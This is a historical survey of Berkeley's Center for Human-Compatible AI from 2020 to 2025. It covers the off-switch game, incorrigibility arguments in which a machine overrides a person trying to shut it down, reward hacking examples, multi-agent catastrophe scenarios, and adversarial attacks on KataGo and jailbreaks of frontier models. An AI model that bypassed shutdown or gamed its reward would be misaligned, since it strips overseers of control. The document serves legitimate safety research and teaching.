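# Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2020 to 2025

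## The Center in 2020: its founding idea, its people and its funding

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, or the Center) at the University of California, Berkeley, researches the safety of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded it in 2016 with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. It is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) states that the Center's objective is to turn the general direction of AI research towards "provably beneficial systems".

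In 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about the Center's founding idea, which is that machines should pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. By 2020 the Center had a mathematical version of this idea, a dozen or so doctoral students working on it and many other topics, and one large funder.

### The standard model and the three principles

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". People supply a fixed objective, and the machine looks for actions that achieve it. The objective may be a goal, such as checkmate, or a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step. A learning system tries to maximize the total of these numbers.

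People state their objectives badly, and a more capable machine does more damage with a bad objective. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. Russell's textbook gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up. Its best plan is to dump the dirt and pick it up again, over and over.

None of this mattered much in the laboratory. A robot that can only roll along a corridor has few ways to carry out "go to the lift" disastrously, and its designers can foresee most of them. In an October 2026 interview, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarises, Russell again argued that the standard model breaks down when the machine has many more options and acts in the open world.

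A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct. Russell's example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do once it has been switched off.

*Human Compatible* replaces the fixed objective with three principles. First, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Second, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Third, its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, including everything people choose, say and do, even reaching for a switch. The first principle does not require the machine to adopt human tastes. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, without wanting any itself.

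### The assistance game

The mathematical form of the proposal is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined an early form of it, shortly before the Center opened. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then Russell's doctoral student, and Russell is a co-author. The game has these parts:

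- a set of states *S* that the world can be in;
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the chance of each next state after the two have acted;
- a reward function that depends on the state, on both actions and on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants and which only the human sees;
- a prior, meaning the starting probabilities of the states and of the values of θ, which both players know;
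- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward. The robot therefore gains by learning θ, and the human gains by teaching the robot, although the rules don't explicitly require learning or teaching.

An example in the paper shows how the human can teach the robot. The human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes the human is acting this way concludes only that θ is above one half, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, the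 two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach to learning rewards from behaviour, assumes that a person acts as if nobody were watching, so it misses this kind of signal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the game is easier to solve than general games of its type. Because θ is the only private information, the game can be rewritten as a planning problem for a single decision-maker, and the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. The rewritten problem is still hard, and no method could handle a large assistance game until CHAI's AssistanceZero in 2025.

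### The off switch, with numbers

The best-known result about uncertain machines concerns a much smaller game. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The payoff is 0 whenever the robot is off.

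Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth +10 to the human, and 0.3 to its being worth −10. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows what the action is worth allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone, because the human's decision reflects information that the robot lacks. It would have no such reason to leave the switch working if the switch were tripped at random, for example by lightning.

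The robot has less reason to wait if it is more confident or if the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting yields 7 − 10*e*, which falls to 4, the value of acting immediately, when *e* reaches 30%. More generally, with these payoffs and an action that looks good on balance, waiting is better than acting immediately only while the human's error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong.

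| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the bottom row, deferring no longer brings a gain, and with a fallible human it brings a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and in some cases want it. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler does not, so a big red off switch on the dashboard would be irresponsible.

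They solved the general case only for a robot whose belief follows a bell curve and a human whose mistakes are mostly about things that matter little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both assumptions as usually unrealistic and showed that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its own estimate of what they want can always do better for them than one that follows every order.

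A designer also cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted was more likely to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### A machine that has learned enough

The main objection to this argument is called fully updated deference. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A machine has reason to defer to a human because the human's decision gives it new information. But the machine can also learn by watching people, and once it has learned everything it can from their behaviour, it learns nothing more from a human reaching for the off switch and has no reason to defer.

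The machine may also have learned the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sums up the objection with an AI that is about to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is properly uncertain about human preferences, but only about which colour people prefer.

*The Off-Switch Game* partly answers this objection. Even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly might lack some fact about the world that the person has, so the switch would still give it information. And if the robot does know better, the person would want it to override their mistake, as with the toddler. The danger is a robot that is more confident than it should be, and the paper makes the designer responsible for representing uncertainty accurately. But the paper also concedes much of the objection. In its game, the switch is the only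 source of information about the objective. If there were other sources, according to the paper, a robot might have reason to disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide.

Russell has since put more emphasis on machines always remaining uncertain about what people want. In The Information's October 2026 interview, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal. A month later, Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported that he still proposed systems that stay uncertain about their goals.

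This helps less than it seems to, because the machine stops deferring once it rates its own judgement as more reliable than the human's, even if it is not certain. Suppose its designers left the true θ out of the possibilities it considers, and it concludes with probability 0.99 that a terrible action is good. A person who is right nine times in ten tries to switch it off. The machine calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 8.9 for waiting, so it acts.

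In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built scenarios in which errors in the machine's model of the reward remove its incentive to accept shutdown. Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that rests on a weaker assumption, such as that programmers got one small, verified module right.

The strength of the objection depends on how far one trusts designers to get the prior and the human model (the machine's model of how a person with given goals will act) roughly right. If they do, a machine that stops deferring does so for good reasons. If they get these wrong, uncertainty about the objective gives no protection in exactly the cases where people wanted an off switch. On the published arguments, the objection seems to hold against uncertainty alone as a safeguard, but it is much weaker against the assistance game as a description of what a helpful machine should do.

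### The textbook, and the method that companies adopted

Russell could spread the idea through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Earlier editions presented AI as the design of agents that maximise an objective their designers supply. The fourth edition, published in 2020, calls this the standard model in its opening chapter and says it is inadequate. It no longer assumes that the machine knows the true objective, and it covers assistance games and the off-switch problem. But most of the book's algorithms still take an objective as given, because most of the field's algorithms do.

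Meanwhile, developers of large language models were settling on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model further to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF resembles the assistance game in that the machine learns its goal from people. But during that last stage the learned reward is normally a fixed objective again, a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for what people want, and nothing in the method makes the finished model ask when it is unsure. In the Daily Baltic report, Russell objects to the proxy because chatbots are trained to please their users and may tell them what they want to hear even when it is false.

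### People, workshops and interns

Russell was the Center's faculty director. The executive director, Mark Nitzberg, had earned a doctorate in computer vision at Harvard, run a company that made aids for people with low vision, and worked at Amazon after it bought the company. The other founding investigators at Berkeley were the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths, who later moved to Princeton. The founding investigators elsewhere were Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

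CHAI also lists a wide group of affiliates, many from outside computer science, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the philosophers Lara Buchak and Niko Kolodny, the sociologist Marion Fourcade, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Brian Christian, the author of *The Alignment Problem*.

At least eleven people now on the alumni list were doctoral students in 2020, including Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks. Several soon left for AI companies or organisations of their own. Some of the students worked on subjects other than assistance games. Russell lists recommender systems, attacks on deep learning systems, cooperation among several agents and the social effects of AI. He counts 32 papers by the Center's student researchers in the year to April 2023.

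CHAI also invited outsiders to workshops. By June 2023, its annual workshop had grown to over 200 people, who met for three days at the Asilomar conference grounds on the California coast. In October 2022, the Center held its first workshop with government funding, which came from the National Science Foundation. The 51 participants, from fields such as control theory, safety engineering, philosophy and law, set out to draft a research agenda for AI systems that can be proven safe.

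Interns did research with a mentor for shorter periods. One of them, Steven Wang, worked with Hadfield-Menell on how to infer the intended reward from a badly written one, then stayed until 2021 as a research engineer.

It is unclear who directs the Center now. In October 2026, *Meet Our Fellows*, a page of the University of Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, described Russell as Distinguished Professor Emeritus at Berkeley and president of IASEAI, an international association for AI safety. In September 2026, CHAI's page still listed him as professor and Nitzberg as executive director, with no new faculty director. A professor can keep a role in a center after becoming emeritus, and the date Russell became emeritus is not known.

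### The money

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the launch. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, it said that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI than Russell, and that it hoped a well-funded center would make the subject respectable within machine learning. It gave even odds that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

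Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on Open Philanthropy's advice, lists two later grants to the university in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Further money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that pays for staff, interns and computing at university groups. Open Philanthropy first announced $500,000 for the center's interns. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which reproduces the funder's entries, lists $1,050,000 for what appears to be the same grant, with a note that the amount changed in May 2025.

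| Date | Amount | Paid to | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | UC Berkeley | Launch of the Center | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | $200,000 over two years | UC Berkeley | Graduate students and postdocs | Good Ventures |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | BERI | Machine learning researchers and other support | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 over five years (total revised in April 2024) | UC Berkeley | Research and student training | Good Ventures |
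| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | BERI | A compute cluster and a part-time administrator | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 over two years, later $1,050,000 | BERI | Interns' stipends, software and computing | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |

These grants total about $20.6 million, using the larger figure for the interns. BERI had also received earlier grants for its work with CHAI, in 2017 and January 2019. The 2021 grant averages $2.4 million a year, roughly double the rate of the first. This is still far below the $7 million a year that Russell told the funder in 2016 the Center could eventually use.

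Other donors are harder to trace. The 2023 progress report credits "gifts from independent donors" without naming any. In 2016 Russell had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, all for his own research and his students. In 2022 he became a senior fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $775,000 to Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, which is separate from CHAI.

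The five-year grant of 2021 ran out around January 2026. No renewal had come to light by December of that year.

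## 2020 to 2022: reward theory, risks from many AI systems, and the first graduates leave

The Center's founding idea was to build machines that stay uncertain about their goals, but most machines in use still maximised a fixed reward function that engineers had written or a learning algorithm had estimated. Two CHAI papers from this period are about how to tell when such a function is wrong and how much harm a wrong one does.

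### Comparing reward functions

Researchers usually check a learned reward function by training a system on it and watching what the system does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) pointed out that training can fail even when the reward function is right, and that a system can behave well, for now, with a wrong one. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to rank C above B, with A still first. The system chooses A, so nobody notices the error until A is unavailable and the system chooses C, the person's least preferred option.

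They wanted to compare reward functions directly. Subtracting one from another doesn't work, because very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. So does "potential shaping", which gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state.

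Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has two steps. The first removes the shaping. It replaces each reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γ*R*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S′*)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states and actions (the capital letters). The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over some sample of moves and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for functions that always call for the same behaviour and 1 for exact opposites.

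In a small example, a robot can be out or at home, the discount factor is 0.5, and all four moves have equal weight. Reward X gives 1 for every step that ends at home. Reward Y gives 4 for coming home and −4 for leaving. Reward Z gives 1 for coming home and 0 for leaving.

| Move | X | Y | Z | X adjusted | Y adjusted | Z adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out to out | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.375 |
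| Out to home | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Home to out | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.125 |
| Home to home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.125 |

Under Y, the average reward is 2 for moves from out, −2 for moves from home, and 0 for all moves together. The adjusted reward for coming home is therefore 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0 = 1. After the first step Y is X doubled, so the distance between them is 0, even though they look unrelated. The best plan under both is to go home and stay there. Z is 0.53 away from X, although it looks closer to X than Y does. The best plan under Z is to leave and come back forever, a loop much like that of Russell's cleaning robot.

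In a simulated maze, the distance predicted how well systems would score after training. Two reward functions, one learned from reward labels and one from preference comparisons, were 0.04 and 0.07 away from the true one, and systems trained on them scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two functions learned by a form of inverse reinforcement learning were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and systems trained on them scored −27 and −31. The gap remained when the researchers moved the maze's wall.

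The measured distance between two reward functions depends heavily on which moves are sampled. Gleave and colleagues designed a misleading reward function, identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a spot the robot rarely visits. A system trained on this function scored −30, yet the function's distance from the true one was only 0.017 with moves from a random walk and almost zero with an expert's moves. Only a mixture of random and expert moves revealed the problem, giving a distance of 0.40.

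*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objected that EPIC's first step evaluates learned functions on moves outside their training data, where their outputs are inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues had proved that a small EPIC distance limits the loss from training on the wrong function, but their limit grows with the size of the rewards. *STARC* (2023) proved that no measure built like EPIC is "sound". Roughly, a measure is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour. Researchers still extend EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), for example, adapts it to cases with few sampled moves. But outside benchmarks nobody has the true reward function to compare with, so EPIC is mainly useful for testing learning methods and can't certify a finished system.

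### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assumed that the designer can't write down everything people care about, and asked when that becomes disastrous. Their model rests on four assumptions:

- People value several goods, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another.
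- The robot's proxy rises with some of the goods and ignores the rest.
- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If the world settles down under these assumptions, every ignored good ends at its lowest possible level. That level might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the exact condition for a catastrophe. Loosely, it requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If so, and if an ignored good can fall low enough, then optimising the proxy, however cleverly, eventually takes people below any given level of well-being.

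For example, a video site might divide 100 units of attention between two goods, entertainment and reliable news. Users gain one point each time either good doubles and lose one point each time it halves. The site's proxy for their score measures only entertainment.

| Entertainment | News | Proxy score | Users' true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
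| 99 | 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.0 |

At first, users gain as the proxy rises. After the halfway point they lose, and near the end the site cuts nearly all the remaining news for a gain in the proxy too small to show in the table. The true score can fall without limit unless the amount of news has a minimum. The paper's own example is a recommender system with four goods (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being). The total eventually fell below its starting point whichever two goods the designers put in the proxy.

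Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold constant every good the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to build, because the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the human to update the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the goods that matter most at the margin. On the video site, that would mean asking for more entertainment up to 50 units and then stopping. Updating works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with the updates. If the robot might waste resources, the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

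This is good support for Russell's case against the standard model, but only for optimisation pushed to the limit. A site that stopped at 50 units would have left its users better off, and the theorem does not establish when further optimisation starts to harm them. Besides omitting something that matters, a proxy can fail by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that is correct except that it also rewards an intermediate state, at one twentieth of the reward for the real goal. Reaching the goal sends the agent back for a very long wait, so the agent earns more proxy reward per step by staying in the intermediate state forever.

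### A definition of reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the observation that proxies are usually sensible when people choose them. The definition starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy leads to. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did.

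In a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. With normal driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But the cars optimised for average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the system for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, measuring gains in standard deviations,

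true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)),

where *r* is the correlation and χ² measures how far the situations the system gets into differ from those of the base policy. If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25 and guarantees nothing.

Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind in RLHF. It uses a measure called KL divergence to compare the probabilities of the system's actions with those of the base policy. For a chatbot giving single answers, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations, but in longer tasks the two comparisons can give different results. A simulated insulin controller gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but over time its patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

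The table gives the true reward in four tests, where higher is better.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
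| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every system hacked its reward. The new penalty did better than the usual one in every test, though only slightly for the chatbot, whose "true" reward was just a larger reward model. These results use the penalty strength that worked best, but a real designer can't see the true reward and so couldn't choose the strength this way. In the pandemic test, the penalty prevented disaster but captured little of the possible improvement because it kept the system close to a mediocre base policy.

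Other researchers have used the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that, under the paper's assumptions, its corrected reward functions are not hackable. This is probably the most usable of the three results for engineering. It also departs from the assistance game, because the proxy stays fixed.

### Many people and many machines

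The work described so far concerns one designer and one machine. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and research scientist at CHAI who also founded BERI, thought the field paid too much attention to that case. He and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal wrote a long research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020).

Its central concept is "prepotent" AI, meaning technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was deployed. Such a system need not be more intelligent than people. A virus can kill a much cleverer organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Critch and Krueger argue that because humans need particular temperatures, air, water and food that machines don't, most large, unstoppable changes to the planet would kill us unless someone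 took great care to prevent it.

They then sort the ways of handing tasks to AI by how many people and systems are involved. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that an arrangement with one person and one system won't last. Once somebody can reliably direct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, its makers will want to sell copies, and rivals will imitate it. A technique that makes one system obey one person could then make things worse by giving many competing groups powerful tools before they have any way to coordinate.

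The agenda also includes a hopeful example, in which countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Its contrasting example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and share prices collapsed within minutes. Critch and Krueger don't try to settle which precedent is the better guide, but they say it is wise to prepare. They list 29 research directions, with the possible harmful side effects of each. Twelve of the directions concern one person and one AI system, and only four concern many people and many systems.

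In 2023, Critch published *TASRA* with Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had treated humanity and its machines as if they were one person and one robot. *TASRA* calls this view "not enough". It sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible, using a series of yes-or-no questions about whether one identifiable group created the technology and whether that group expected a large effect on society, foresaw harm, intended harm, or was acting for a state.

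| Type of risk | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | Automated companies that trade mostly with one another |
| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected little effect | A leaked collection of machine-written hate speech |
| Worse than expected | Creators who meant well | An email assistant that learns to make its users anxious |
| Wilful indifference | Creators who accept harm as a side effect | A company that keeps a profitable but harmful product |
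| Criminal weaponisation | Non-state creators who intend harm | Terrorism |
| State weaponisation | Governments | War or repression |

Critch's emphasis shows in the first row. In the paper's "production web" story, companies automate their management because competitors undercut those that don't. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly deal with one another because it is faster, until together they need no human input. Living standards rise at first. By the time people realise that the firms are using up farmland, water and oxygen, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. All this happens without any single machine rebelling or any single company doing anything unusual.

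An assistance game would not prevent this. Critch and Russell say it reduces a machine's incentive to deceive its user, because deception corrupts the machine's information about what the user wants. But they note that its simplest form ignores the possibility that the machine changes people's preferences. To address the production web, they propose regulating algorithms much as food and drugs are regulated, and having institutions monitor how automated companies interact worldwide.

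The categories cover every case because the questions that define them leave no gaps. Critch and Russell admit that this alone proves little, since sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. The stories show how harms could come about but do not estimate their likelihood. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that TASRA also does not consider how many people it takes to cause a catastrophe, or explicitly address the death of everyone. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combines many lists of AI risks into one database, includes TASRA among its sources.

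### Encultured AI

Critch also tried to build a place to study such interactions. He founded Encultured AI with Nick Hay, a former doctoral student of Russell's. Protocol Labs' *Encultured AI* dates the company to 2021 and places it in Oakland, California. LessWrong's *Encultured AI* describes it as a for-profit public benefit corporation.

Encultured AI planned to make a video game. In its announcement, the company argued that a world where many people are having fun in different ways would be a good place to test AI systems. It said that if a new system spoiled the game, by wrecking things or by subtly changing the players' culture, the system probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world either. The company hoped eventually to challenge leading AI laboratories to build systems whose play people would endorse. One reader asked why it didn't modify an existing game such as Minecraft,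 since a new game could fail for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Another was reassured that the team included an experienced game developer.

The company then moved into healthcare, which had nearly been its first choice. The founders had liked the field's direct link to people's well-being, but Encultured AI said they were put off by privacy rules that make medical data hard to get. According to Foresight Institute's page *Andrew Critch*, the company now does business as HealthcareAgents, and Critch is its full-time chief executive and spends about one day a week at CHAI. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers help with patient advocacy and support for clinicians, mostly in the United States. There is no sign that the game was released, so the experiment in which many people and many AI systems share a world has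 not been run.

### Where people went

Hadfield-Menell became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he runs an alignment group. Andrea Bajcsy, who works on safe interaction between people and robots, went to Carnegie Mellon. Karthika Mohan, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center until 2021, is at Oregon State, according to CHAI. Caroline Jeanmaire, who managed the Center's partnerships, left in 2021 and later began a doctorate in public policy at Oxford. Paria Rashidinejad stayed in Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher after her doctorate.

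Several of the others went to Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah joined in 2020, when it was still called DeepMind, and came to lead work on the safety of advanced AI there. Michael Dennis, the second author of the EPIC paper, had joined by the time Russell wrote his 2023 progress report. In early 2024 Anca Dragan, one of the Center's founding investigators, took charge of AI safety and alignment at the company while remaining on Berkeley's faculty. CHAI's people page still lists only her Berkeley post. Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins went to OpenAI.

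Some graduates joined or started organisations devoted to AI safety. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022 and directs it. TASRA opens with that organisation's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Lawrence Chan went to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Gleave started FAR AI.

People from the Center thus went to work at most of the places where AI safety research happens, and Dragan and Shah became leaders at one of the largest companies. It is less clear that they took the Center's founding idea with them. Their employers train models mainly with RLHF and related methods, so in practice they have worked more on making the standard model safer than on replacing it.

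### A newsletter and a podcast

Shah was also known for the *Alignment Newsletter*, which he started in 2018 while a doctoral student at the Center. It summarised new papers and blog posts on AI safety and gave his opinion of them. For some years it was the easiest way for people outside the few groups working on the subject to keep up. Issues became less frequent after he moved to DeepMind. He sent out the last two in July 2022, after a gap of about half a year. The final issue, number 173, covered DeepMind's recent work on language models.

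Daniel Filan, another doctoral student at the Center, started *AXRP*, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in December 2020. He interviews researchers at length about particular papers and presses them on their assumptions. Gleave, Shah and Critch were his first three guests. The podcast outlasted the newsletter, and Filan was still releasing episodes in 2025.

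## 2022 to 2025: Go attacks, language models and a larger assistance game

Adam Gleave, the first author of the EPIC paper, finished his doctorate in the year to April 2023 and moved to FAR AI, the non-profit he had started. It researches AI safety, tests companies' models and runs events for the field. Its December 2025 workshop in San Diego drew over 300 people, more than any of its earlier workshops. In his opening talk, *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025) reported that within a week or two of testing, FAR AI had found "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting past a model's safeguards, for both Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's o3.

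FAR AI and CHAI worked together on an earlier attack, against programs that play the board game Go.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The idea came from Gleave's time as a student. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots that played simple sports. In one game, a runner tried to cross a line while the attacker, playing as a blocker, tried to stop it. The attacker trained for less than 3% as long as the runner had, and learned to lie on the ground in a contorted position. It won 86% of its games without standing up, while an ordinary blocker won 47%. Seeing the attacker was enough to make the runner fail, since a runner that could not see the attacker's position beat it 99% of the time.

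This attacker uses an adversarial policy, a way of playing that is trained to make one particular opponent fail and need not be good otherwise. Extra training protected the runner against this attacker, but a new attacker, then trained by the same method as the first, beat the runner.

The robots were not very good at their sports, so stronger systems might not have failed in the same way. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, was a harder target. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. With enough search, it plays far better than any human.

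In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but this attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

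The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and trained a second attacker.

The second attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

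This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 positions searched per move. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily because it isn't good at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

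KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They continued to attack KataGo as its developer added more examples, trained a copy of KataGo for nine rounds against improving attackers, and built a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer.

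| Defended program | Positions it searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
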